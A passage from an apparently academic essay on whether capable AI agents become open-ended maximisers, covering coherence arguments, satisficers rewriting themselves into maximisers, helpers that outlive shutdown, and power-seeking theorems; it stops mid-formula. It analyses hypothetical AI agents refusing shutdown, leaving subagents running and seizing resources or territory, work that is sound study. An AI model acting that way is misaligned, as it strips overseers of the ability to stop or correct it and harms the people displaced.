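Competence could still matter. A company that kept paying to undo its own decisions would want to stop, and an AI might face opponents who could read its code and search for weaknesses. Bales accepts that training and competition may push AI systems towards expected utility maximising, especially in situations that they often meet or that opponents are likely to exploit. This weaker claim seems reasonable, but an agent could respond by fixing its most damaging mistakes and still have incomplete or inconsistent preferences about many other things.

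### What a utility function would tell us

Even if competent agents do maximise expected utility, we may learn little about what they will do. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah gives a recipe for finding a utility function that fits any behaviour. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the agent's next action. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

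Any agent perfectly maximises a function that scores 1 for the action it takes at each step and 0 for every other action. This is true even of an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Nobody can exploit such an agent, because it has nothing it wants to keep or get. It needn't be stupid either, since it could predict the results of its actions very accurately and never use the predictions.

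This is as-if maximising, and Shah argues that the argument from consistency shows only this unless we limit what can count as an outcome. If outcomes include only plots and money, the manager who paid £3 to get her own plot back is worse off. But then we have assumed that she cares about plots and money, when the argument was supposed to establish what kind of agent she is.

One reply is that strange utility functions are unlikely in practice. Shah agrees that nobody would build the agent that follows the letter "A". He also expects that an agent with a utility function written into its program would usually pursue recognisable goals, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. These are reasonable ways to predict an agent's behaviour, but they rely on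 evidence about how people build agents rather than on the theorem.

Suppose, finally, that all these objections fail, so that every competent agent satisfies the four axioms and has a utility function that describes goals we would recognise. The capped planter already meets this standard, and she can still stop at 10,000 trees. A manager who wanted only a quiet afternoon could satisfy the axioms too.

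The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but they don't require it to want more of anything. Bales notes that an argument for open-ended maximising would also need the premise that advanced agents are likely to have goals that span long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy, such as winning as many games of chess as possible.

A successful argument from consistency would supply one premise of the argument from remaining doubt, which might seem to fill this gap without requiring an unlimited goal. But the argument from remaining doubt also requires other conditions, such as a long horizon and a single goal.

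## Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser

Even if inconsistency does an agent little harm, a satisficer might have another reason to become an expected utility maximiser: if it could rewrite its own program, this might be an easy way to meet its standard. Whether it would then be open-ended depends on its utility function. A satisficer that values every extra tree would become the boundless planter, while one that values extra trees only up to a limit would become the capped planter.

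### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short post from 2011. His satisficer has a utility function U and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. It can stay as it is or turn itself into a maximiser of the same U. Armstrong claimed that

$$E[U \mid \text{it becomes a maximiser}] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{it stays a satisficer}],$$

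because a maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes chooses a lower one.

Suppose a program has to plant 8,000 trees and has found a plan with 300 steps that would do it. If it became a maximiser, it could still carry out that plan or find a better one, so becoming a maximiser would also meet its goal of 8,000 trees. For a program that can easily edit itself, the change might take only one step. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, unless their designers have taken exceptional care to rule this out.

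A reader objected that a satisficer might do better by being cautious, for example by refusing a lottery ticket that a maximiser would buy. Armstrong answered that this caution makes a satisficer worse at maximising expected utility. He seems right, since U is already supposed to include the agent's attitude to risk. He allowed an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. This could matter a good deal in practice, because people who caught a program rewriting itself into a maximiser would probably shut it down.

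It is less clear that the change would save any effort. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, also points out that no realistic agent can compare every possible action. The program would therefore really become something that searches harder. Unless the search found a shorter plan, the program would still have 300 steps to carry out afterwards. So the change is an easy solution mainly for an agent that doesn't count the work its later self will do.

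### The game show

Several readers asked why a satisficer would need to rewrite itself. If its expected utility is above the threshold, it is already satisfied, and if not, it could make the same choices as a maximiser. One reader replied with a case in which a satisficer couldn't make those choices.

A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he gives her 10. She knows all this in advance.

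If she stays a satisficer and wins the toss, she will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold. Her expected prize before the toss is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8)+\tfrac{1}{2}(9)=8.5,$$

which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, so if she becomes one, her expected prize is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8)+\tfrac{1}{2}(10)=9.$$

Of these two choices, only becoming a maximiser meets her threshold.

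In this example, she has a reason to rewrite herself only if her threshold is above 8.5 paperclips and no higher than 9. If she wanted only 8.5, she could stay as she is. If she wanted 9.5, she would turn down the host's first offer anyway and do just as well as a maximiser.

Her mistake is to use the same threshold before and after the toss. Since losing brings 8 paperclips, she needs 10 from winning to average 9. If she raised her threshold to 10 after a win, she would turn down the first offer and could remain a satisficer. The SatisfIA project's apple-buying robot adjusts its target in much the same way.

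She could also choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it. Armstrong thought a satisficer that could do this would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. Another reader pointed out that it would still differ from a maximiser whenever several plans met the threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, for instance, it could plan to take the 9 paperclips and go home. The game show therefore gives a short-sighted satisficer a reason to change its rule, but the new rule doesn't have to be maximising.

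### A threshold or a ceiling

Armstrong's argument also depends on what the satisficer is satisfied with. In his version, the agent wants its expected number of paperclips to reach 9. Another reader found it more natural to count any paperclips beyond the ninth as worth nothing, and then maximise the expected value of what remains. If n is the number of paperclips, Armstrong's agent accepts any option for which

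$$E[n] \ge 9,$$

while the reader's agent chooses the option with the highest value of

$$E[\min(n,9)].$$

These rules sound similar, but they can lead to very different choices.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Does it meet Armstrong's threshold? | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| 90% chance of a billion, otherwise none | 900 million | Yes | 8.1 |
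| One in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 10 | Yes | Almost 0 |

Armstrong's agent would accept the last gamble, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. The reader's agent would take the 9 guaranteed paperclips. It would also refuse to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because such a maximiser would take the gamble if offered only the first and last options.

But the reader's agent is already an expected utility maximiser, like the capped planter, so the argument from remaining doubt applies to it. The ceiling prevents wild gambles but can encourage endless checking. Armstrong's agent can stop checking once its expected number is high enough, though the threshold also allows wild gambles.

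An agent could combine the two by accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing 9 paperclips. This would rule out both gambles in the table and let the agent stop at 95%. However, it would also accept becoming a maximiser of that chance, so Armstrong's argument would apply again.

Another critic thought that Armstrong had misdescribed satisficers, because the utility function of an agent content with 9 paperclips should reflect that contentment. The critic compared Armstrong's agent to a supposedly honest man who wants as much money as possible and can suspend the law whenever it gets in his way. Armstrong replied that an agent with contentment built into its utility function is just a maximiser whose utility is bounded. They eventually agreed that they were arguing about the word "satisficer", since satisficers tend to become maximisers on Armstrong's definition and already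 are maximisers on the critic's.

The critic's comparison still seems useful. A person who thinks 8,000 trees are enough usually doesn't experience this as an outside rule she would like to escape, although that doesn't answer Slote's critics.

### What a threshold allows

Outside special cases like the game show, Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer is allowed to become a maximiser. He explained why in a 2017 post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*. Between two plans, a maximiser chooses the one with higher expected utility. If the worse plan meets a satisficer's threshold, the better one must meet it too, so the satisficer is allowed to choose as a maximiser would but doesn't have to.

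The threshold also allows the agent to do worse than it could, so its designers would have reason to worry about it doing too little as well as too much. Arbital gives the example of an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.95 and has a plan worth 0.98. It could follow this plan 97% of the time and otherwise do something worthless, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95.

To predict what a satisficer will do, we need to know how it picks among acceptable plans. A comment on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) suggests describing a satisficer by its utility function, its threshold and the order in which it considers its options. A well-behaved satisficer would first consider options that take little effort and have few side effects. If it had to keep a room at the right brightness, it would try adjusting the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block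 the sun, and it would almost certainly never get as far as considering destroying the sun.

An agent like this would become a maximiser only if rewriting itself came early in the order. That might happen if the order depended on the agent's own effort, since editing a few lines of code is easy. It would be much less likely if the agent also considered what its later self would do, but someone would have to build in that concern, which Armstrong thought would be very hard to specify. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that an agent could start maximising without dramatically changing itself, because at many points in its thinking, taking the highest-ranked option may be just as easy as taking a random good one.

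Satisficing permits an agent to turn itself into a maximiser, and this is more worrying if the agent rewrites itself often. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximiser, for example, is stable in wanting paperclips, much as Omohundro's chess robot would refuse to start valuing draughts. But a satisficer may approve a maximising successor, so its satisficing isn't reflectively stable.

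Suppose a satisficer rewrites itself a hundred times, with a 1% chance each time of becoming a maximiser. If maximisers never change back, the chance that it is still a satisficer at the end is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After five hundred rewrites, the chance is less than 1%. An agent with a goal lasting centuries might well rewrite itself that often.

The calculation assumes that the chance doesn't fall and that the change is permanent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that, under certain assumptions, a maximiser will keep its utility function. The maximiser must know what effects rewriting itself would have, take them into account, and judge the future by its present utility function. A maximiser that doesn't realise it can modify itself may do so by accident, so not every maximiser is stable either.

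Armstrong's argument therefore gives designers a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone, since they want a guarantee against dangerous behaviour and a threshold permits it. But the argument doesn't support his conclusion that satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous. A satisficer that usually takes the first simple plan it finds could meet its threshold for years without ever considering becoming a maximiser.

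### Helpers that carry on

An agent that can't change its own program could still build another agent to do the work. Suppose the capped planter hires a contractor and promises to pay him for every tree he plants. She goes home when she has her 10,000 trees, but he keeps planting. If she cares only about having 10,000 trees, she has no reason to put a limit in the contract, as she would if she also cared about saving money or keeping some land clear.

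This problem affects expected utility maximisers with a ceiling as well as satisficers. Either kind of agent can stop while its helper continues the project without limit. The helper could be a machine, a company or a person paid on commission.

Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* discusses a similar problem with machines that are supposed to switch themselves off. Switching off a machine achieves little if it leaves behind other machines and subcontractors still trying to finish its work. Tyler proposed that the machine should count any machines it builds as parts of itself and switch them off too, and that it should keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop. He also proposed a quiet period before the machine is switched off, during which it gains utility only by not doing its usual work. This would give it a reason to make sure its helpers had stopped as well.

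Tyler also noticed a dilemma about how far ahead such a machine should look. If it cares about what happens after it is switched off, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage the future. If it cares about nothing after a deadline, such as the year 2100, it may stop then, but it has no reason to prevent damage that will appear only later, so it could leave its waste for others to deal with.

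Managers deal with a version of this problem by putting end dates in contracts and checking on their contractors. But these methods work partly because the contractor isn't far more capable than the manager. A very capable helper might be hard to stop if it tried to keep working.

Forbidding an agent to build anything that pursues a goal would rule out too much. Even a thermostat pushes a room towards a particular temperature. Arbital suggests that a mild agent could be allowed to build helpers as long as they were equally mild, with the effort of all its helpers counting as its own. Nobody has a precise way to measure this, though. (A quantilizer has some protection already, since building a powerful maximiser would be a very unusual action in its trusted range.)

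### An agent that stays within a range

Armstrong's 2017 post describes an agent that doesn't become a maximiser. It wants its expected utility to stay within a range, so a result can be too good as well as too bad.

In his example, the agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One of the actions will disappear at random, and the agent must then choose between the other two. It can decide beforehand what to choose from each pair, which gives it eight possible policies.

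| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

Only the first two policies have an average in the right range, and both are circular. In the first, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. An expected utility maximiser with fixed preferences between the three actions could choose like this only if it were indifferent between all of them. But then it would find the other six policies just as acceptable, and this agent does not.

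The agent could also wait to see which action disappears before committing itself, then take the 5 if it is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. Armstrong noted that this works only because of the numbers he chose. If the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, the circular policies would still average 5, but an agent that waited might be left with only 0 and 4 to choose from. It would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself beforehand to follow a circular policy, which would not make it a maximiser.

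This is an exception to the claim that agents able to rewrite themselves will become expected utility maximisers, but it doesn't show that every agent of this kind will avoid maximising. In a companion post, *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong noted that without uncertainty, the agent can turn itself into a maximiser of a different function, which scores 1 for results in the range and 0 for all others.

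Armstrong didn't think the design was any safer. It rules out always following the most extreme plan, but lets the agent choose at random between that plan and a useless one. The SatisfIA project's example of an agent choosing at random between an ice age and runaway global warming shows the same weakness.

A reader worried that the agent might also gather endless resources to make sure it stays in its range. Armstrong replied that the agent could do this but wouldn't have to. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 is already acceptable, because its expected score is 0.9. Small doubts about the agent's own calculations might lower this to 0.89, which is still in the range.

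But the agent may have a reason to avoid learning the truth. Suppose a manager wants an expected total of between 4,000 and 6,000 trees, and thinks it equally likely that 10,000 of her trees are alive or that they are all dead. Her expected total is 5,000, so she is satisfied as long as she doesn't look. Armstrong gave a similar example, in which an agent prefers not to watch a video that would settle a question.

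In his 2015 post, Armstrong had tried to describe more directly what people hope for in a satisficer. It shouldn't cause large changes for small gains, and its existence should matter little to agents with other goals. It also shouldn't give much help to an agent that maximises the same utility function, or much resistance to one that minimises it. A reader objected to the last condition, because a satisficer about to fall below its threshold would use everything it had to stop the minimiser. Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid exactly this, and that he wanted the threshold to depend on how hard the goal was to achieve, much as Simon's house seller lowers his price when offers are scarce.

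For the forest keeper, this would mean accepting a smaller forest if an arsonist made the present one too hard to protect. That would limit how much land and money she might seize to defend it. But a charity that lowered its standard whenever malaria was hard to control might never end the disease. An agent with a large goal has to keep trying when the work is hard, so its designers would need to decide which difficulties should make it settle for less.

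## Whether agents with most values, maximisers or not, seek power

An agent that keeps trying when the work is hard will often want more money, staff or influence, whether it is a maximiser or a satisficer. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is the most exact form of the claim that this happens whatever the agent values. He argues that agents with a wide range of goals will probably seek the same means. The thesis allows exceptions, such as an agent that wants only to be switched off. Because the thesis is about how common this behaviour is, mathematicians can test it by fixing a situation, varying the agent's goal and counting how often the agent seeks power.

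In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that power could be useful to most agents without most of them pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

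Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could gather resources with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means for power to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts can support his conclusion.

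### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a mathematical theory of how often different goals lead to the same behaviour. In its model, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move the world from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that brings it the most reward over time, so it is an expected utility maximiser.

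Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from now on if it acts optimally. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the step before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

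Suppose, for example, that each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A robot switched off for good stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of one state. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms has more power, because it will choose the room with the higher reward, which averages 2/3.

Now suppose the robot can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, under different names. If no other route leads to either set of options, then going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. This is because swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, while staying on usually leads to many states, so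 most reward functions favour staying on.

"Most" here means most of these swapped versions of a reward function, regardless of how likely each one is. If we know a robot's reward function favours left, we know it will go left, however many other functions would have sent it right.

### Decision rules that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent can show the same tendency without following an optimal policy. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man takes option A, a ghost kills him. If he takes option B, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

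| Cherry | Apple | Death | Maximiser's choice | Satisficer's chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | B | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | B | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | B | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | B | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | A | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | A | 50% |

The expected utility maximiser chooses B in four assignments and A in two. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random among those it accepts. If death is worth 0, both acceptable outcomes are behind B, so it is certain to choose B. Otherwise, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose A or B. It is therefore certain to choose B in two assignments and evenly split in four. (Turner and Tadepalli's summary says that two-thirds of the assignments favour B under every rule they tabulate, but for the satisficer it is only one-third, and the rest are ties.)

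Averaged over all six assignments, however, the satisficer and the maximiser both choose B two-thirds of the time. An agent that picked an outcome at random, or one that always tried to get the worst outcome, would do the same. Two of the three outcomes are behind B, and each outcome takes every value equally often, so any rule based only on the values will choose B two-thirds of the time on average. The two-thirds figure reflects where the outcomes are and doesn't measure how strongly the agent wants power.

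Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind their result retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it chooses A, we could make it choose B by swapping some of the values. For example, the maximiser chooses A when death is worth 10. If we swap death's value with the cherry's or the apple's, it chooses B. Each assignment that leads to A therefore yields two that lead to B, and no two of these are the same. In general, if there are n such swaps and they always produce different assignments, at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A. So if B leads to 500 times as many outcomes as A, the assignments that favour B can outnumber those that favour A by at least 500 to one.

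The theorem also covers quantilizers and agents that take the best of a few randomly chosen options. It doesn't cover an agent that always chooses A, since no swap would change its choice.

It doesn't cover every satisficer either. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random from the acceptable outcomes, but a satisficer could instead consider its options in a fixed order, checking A first and looking at B only if A isn't good enough. With a threshold of 3, it accepts death in the four assignments where death is worth 5 or 10, and chooses B in only two. This rule isn't retargetable. If death is worth 5 and the cherry is worth 10, swapping their values raises death's value to 10, so the satisficer still accepts death.

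But if we raise the threshold to 7, the same satisficer accepts death only when death is worth 10, so it makes the same choices as the maximiser. The effect is stronger when good outcomes are rare. Suppose only one outcome in a thousand meets a satisficer's standard, and it always considers being switched off first. If we assign the values at random, it will refuse to be switched off 999 times out of 1,000. A satisficer with modest standards therefore need not seek power, but an ambitious one may seek it almost as often as a maximiser.

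Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not have sent it elsewhere. A more capable algorithm can learn to reach many rooms, and its designers can change where it goes by changing what they reward.

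### When more power means a more likely choice

Tarsney studies a more general kind of agent, which makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and it isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, but we know nothing else about what it wants. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and we can't rule out any set of preferences. Tarsney calls this a random agent. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a goal such as power, depending on what a random agent does when it has to choose between two situations and one offers more power:

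- weak convergence: it is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the other one;
- strict convergence: it is more likely to choose the situation with more power;
- absolute convergence: it chooses the situation with more power with probability 1.

On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose a grant would let a manager do everything she can do now and some other things. The added options would help her with some possible goals and hinder her with none, so power is strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because with some goals she would have no use for the added options. But if the grant expands her options in every direction, so that she can do at least slightly better whatever her goals are, power is absolutely convergent. She would then give up something for the grant,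 or take a small risk to get it.

Most real choices aren't like this, because they close off some possibilities while opening others. Counting the possibilities isn't a reliable alternative, since having more of them doesn't always make a situation more attractive. For example, suppose a manager can accept the first contract below, or a second one that lets her choose between two mixtures of chances.

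| | Chance of an oak wood | Chance of a pine wood | Chance of a birch wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Second contract, mixture 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Second contract, mixture 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

Mixture 1 is the first contract with oak and pine swapped, so the second contract offers a copy of the first and something extra. But a manager who prefers oaks to pines will take the first contract, and one who prefers pines will take the second. A random agent is equally likely to be either, so the extra choice makes no difference. Power in this looser sense is only weakly convergent. (If the second contract had expanded the copied possibilities in every direction, it would have been strictly convergent.)

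Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict, even weakly, what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it choose one outcome to have a 3/12 chance and leaves the rest with a 1/12 chance each.

An agent that is easy to please might score nine outcomes as 1 and the other as 0. The first position is worth 1 to it, because it can rule out the bad outcome, and the second is worth only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might score one outcome as 1 and the others as 0. The first position is worth 1/9 to this agent, and the second 1/4. To predict which position a random agent will probably choose, we need to know whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please. We don't know this, because we don't know their goals.

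The problem mostly disappears if the agent can reach absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is almost as good. But whether the agent will try for it still depends on what it already has. Suppose its best outcome scores 1, its worst scores 0, and a failed attempt to take power would bring about the worst. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.2 should try if its chance of success is above 20%. If the capped planter is already 99% sure of her trees, she should try only if her chance is above 99%.

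Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world like today's, where power is divided among many agents and seeking it is risky. His theorems apply only to expected utility maximisers, and he doubts that every capable agent must be one.

### What random desires make more likely

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion with different assumptions. He gives each possible world a random score for how much the agent wants it. The scores are independent, and every world has the same expected score. The worlds are detailed enough to include what the agent does, so no two actions lead to the same world. In a single choice between any two actions, a random agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is accepting a fortune and the other is refusing it.

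With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose some actions than others. Suppose two actions each lead to a known world, while a third could lead to any of a thousand worlds with equal probability. The value of the third action is an average of a thousand random scores, so it will be close to the overall average. The third action is therefore best roughly when the other two are both below average, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each of the other two is best about three-eighths of the time. The agent is therefore biased towards actions that leave less to chance.

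Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, the probability of choosing any given one of n actions is at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

With three actions, that is 25%, so we can never be very confident that the agent won't do something.

When an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two further biases, towards preserving its desires and towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such. Improving its own mind might even leave more to chance, because the agent doesn't know what it would choose afterwards. A bias also needn't make an action more likely than not. With ten options, an action that the agent chooses 12% of the time is already more likely than average. (Even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality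 doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.)

One objection is that the even odds apply only to two particular courses of action. Buying land might make a thousand new plans possible, so most of the best plans might begin with buying land even though no single plan has an advantage over another. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow accepts that an early action gains an advantage if it opens up more plans. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger in the land example.

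The assumption that the scores are independent is also unrealistic. A planter who loves a world with 10,000 oaks will probably love a similar world with 10,001. And Gallow's agent may care as much about how it gets something as about what it gets. An agent that mostly wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might dislike stopping to gather more computers. Turner and colleagues and Tarsney instead treat an outcome as the same however the agent reached it.

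The second approach seems closer to the truth for an agent with a large, long-term goal. A charity that wants to end malaria cares mainly about whether malaria ends, so it will welcome money that makes this more likely. But it may also care about its methods and refuse to steal.

### From possible goals to actual goals

These theorems count possible goals, but people don't choose an agent's goals at random. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a similar point about morality. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four acts in every possible way, helping would be best only a quarter of the time. But that gives us no reason to think that a moderately decent person will harm her.

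Thorstad calls this weakness designer neutrality, because the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that, in real training, changing the rewards would change the goals a system learns, so that most reward settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes far beyond what they proved. Even if it is true, developers don't choose settings at random, and they can reject a system that behaves badly in tests.

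The thesis can still be useful if developers can't tell what goals they have produced, because they then can't be very confident that a system lacks a tendency common to most goals. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. He doesn't claim that an AI's goals will be anything like random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems the right ones.

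The counts also depend on how we describe the agent's options. In Thorstad's "Dreamland" example, designers replace the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states. Once there, the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there.

If we accept this conclusion, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we instead think that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't predict what it will do by counting states, and the argument that agents will avoid being switched off relies on that kind of counting.

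Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar difficulty in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts with five actions. Suppose all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. If we shuffle the values of the actions, the best action will be fatal four times out of five. But if we shuffle the values of everything the player might eventually reach, staying alive will usually be best, because a dead player can't reach anything else. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents whose goals concern final outcomes as more worrying, and also more useful.

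Thorstad also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent its thinking with simple models of reward. An agent that capable could probably also understand why overpowering humanity would be wrong. It might not care, but Thorstad thinks that people who predict catastrophe need to argue that it wouldn't.

Agents with large, long-term goals are not a random sample of possible agents. The theorems apply equally to an agent that wants to end malaria and one that wants to sit in a particular chair. Without counting goals, we can expect the first agent to want more power, because ending malaria takes money, staff and the cooperation of governments, and nobody has enough of these yet. This simpler argument is a better reason to expect ambitious agents to seek power, but it also suggests that how much they seek will depend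 on what the task requires.

### From seeking power to open-ended maximising

Turner and colleagues use "power-seeking" in a comparative sense, so an agent that stays alive with a few options seeks more power than one that dies and has none. An agent can seek power in this sense all its life without gathering more than it needs, and at some point it may use up its options to get what it wants. For example, Pac-Man avoids the ghost to reach a piece of fruit, and reaching it ends this simplified game.

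On their definition, each extra option also adds less power than the last in simple cases. If each state's reward is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that can settle in any of n states has power n/(n + 1).

| States the robot can choose from | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

Going from one state to ten adds about 0.41, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.01. A robot that had to work hard or take a risk to get the last 900 states would usually do better without them. But if a few states could be vastly better than the rest, the value of each extra state would shrink more slowly.

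An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to open-ended maximising. As Thorstad explains it, they imagine a universe divided into regions and an agent whose utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, and taking resources from there would increase its total utility elsewhere, every optimal plan will take them. If it does care, but its utilities for the region's best and worst states differ by at most c, it will still take the resources whenever it gains more than c elsewhere by doing so.

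In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main example, the agent wants to set as many bits as possible to 1, and cares about some regions more than others. This goal is open-ended from the start, like that of Omohundro's chess robot. Thorstad mentions bounded utility as one of several familiar ways to make such trade-offs less attractive. He also points out that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live.

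The theorem can also apply to the capped planter if she has any doubt about her trees and doesn't care at all about the next valley. In her case, it leads to the same conclusion as the argument from remaining doubt.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that discount the future very little will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They didn't prove this, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow from their theorems. For example, an agent might keep more options open by not disempowering other people, because disempowering them would leave it fewer agents to deal with. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so agreeable that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents that want different things and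 won't give way to each other are more likely to compete for power.

An agent can also be dangerous without being an open-ended maximiser. A satisficer with a very high standard might take over a country to meet it. So might a planter who wants only a limited number of trees but has a little doubt about whether she has secured them. Even if the agent never wanted anything more, the people who lived there would still have lost their country.

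## How far present AI systems behave as maximisers

Theorems about possible goals don't show which goals AI systems actually have, so we also need evidence from the systems themselves. Most of it concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these models to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

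### Long tasks and long-term goals

AI systems can now work for hours on one software project, but this does not by itself show that they are developing long-term goals. Finishing a long task takes skill and persistence, whereas having a long-term goal means caring about what happens much later. A contractor might spend three years planting a forest and never think about it again after he is paid, while his client might care about the forest's condition in three hundred years but be too disorganised to plant any of it.

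Measurements of how long a task an AI can finish are evidence of persistence, not of open-ended maximising. Suppose an AI spends ten hours repairing a company's website. It is persistent, since it has to keep track of what it has tried, notice when a repair fails and return to the problem. If it also wanted the website to work for the next ten years, it might neglect today's repairs to influence later ones, for example by urging the company to hire more engineers. Its ability to work for ten hours doesn't tell us whether it would do this.

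### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible events. The events came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model had to reply with only "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped.

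They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they let the utility of each outcome vary randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility m(x) and variance v(x), the model should choose x over y with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m(x)-m(y)}{\sqrt{v(x)+v(y)}}\right),$$

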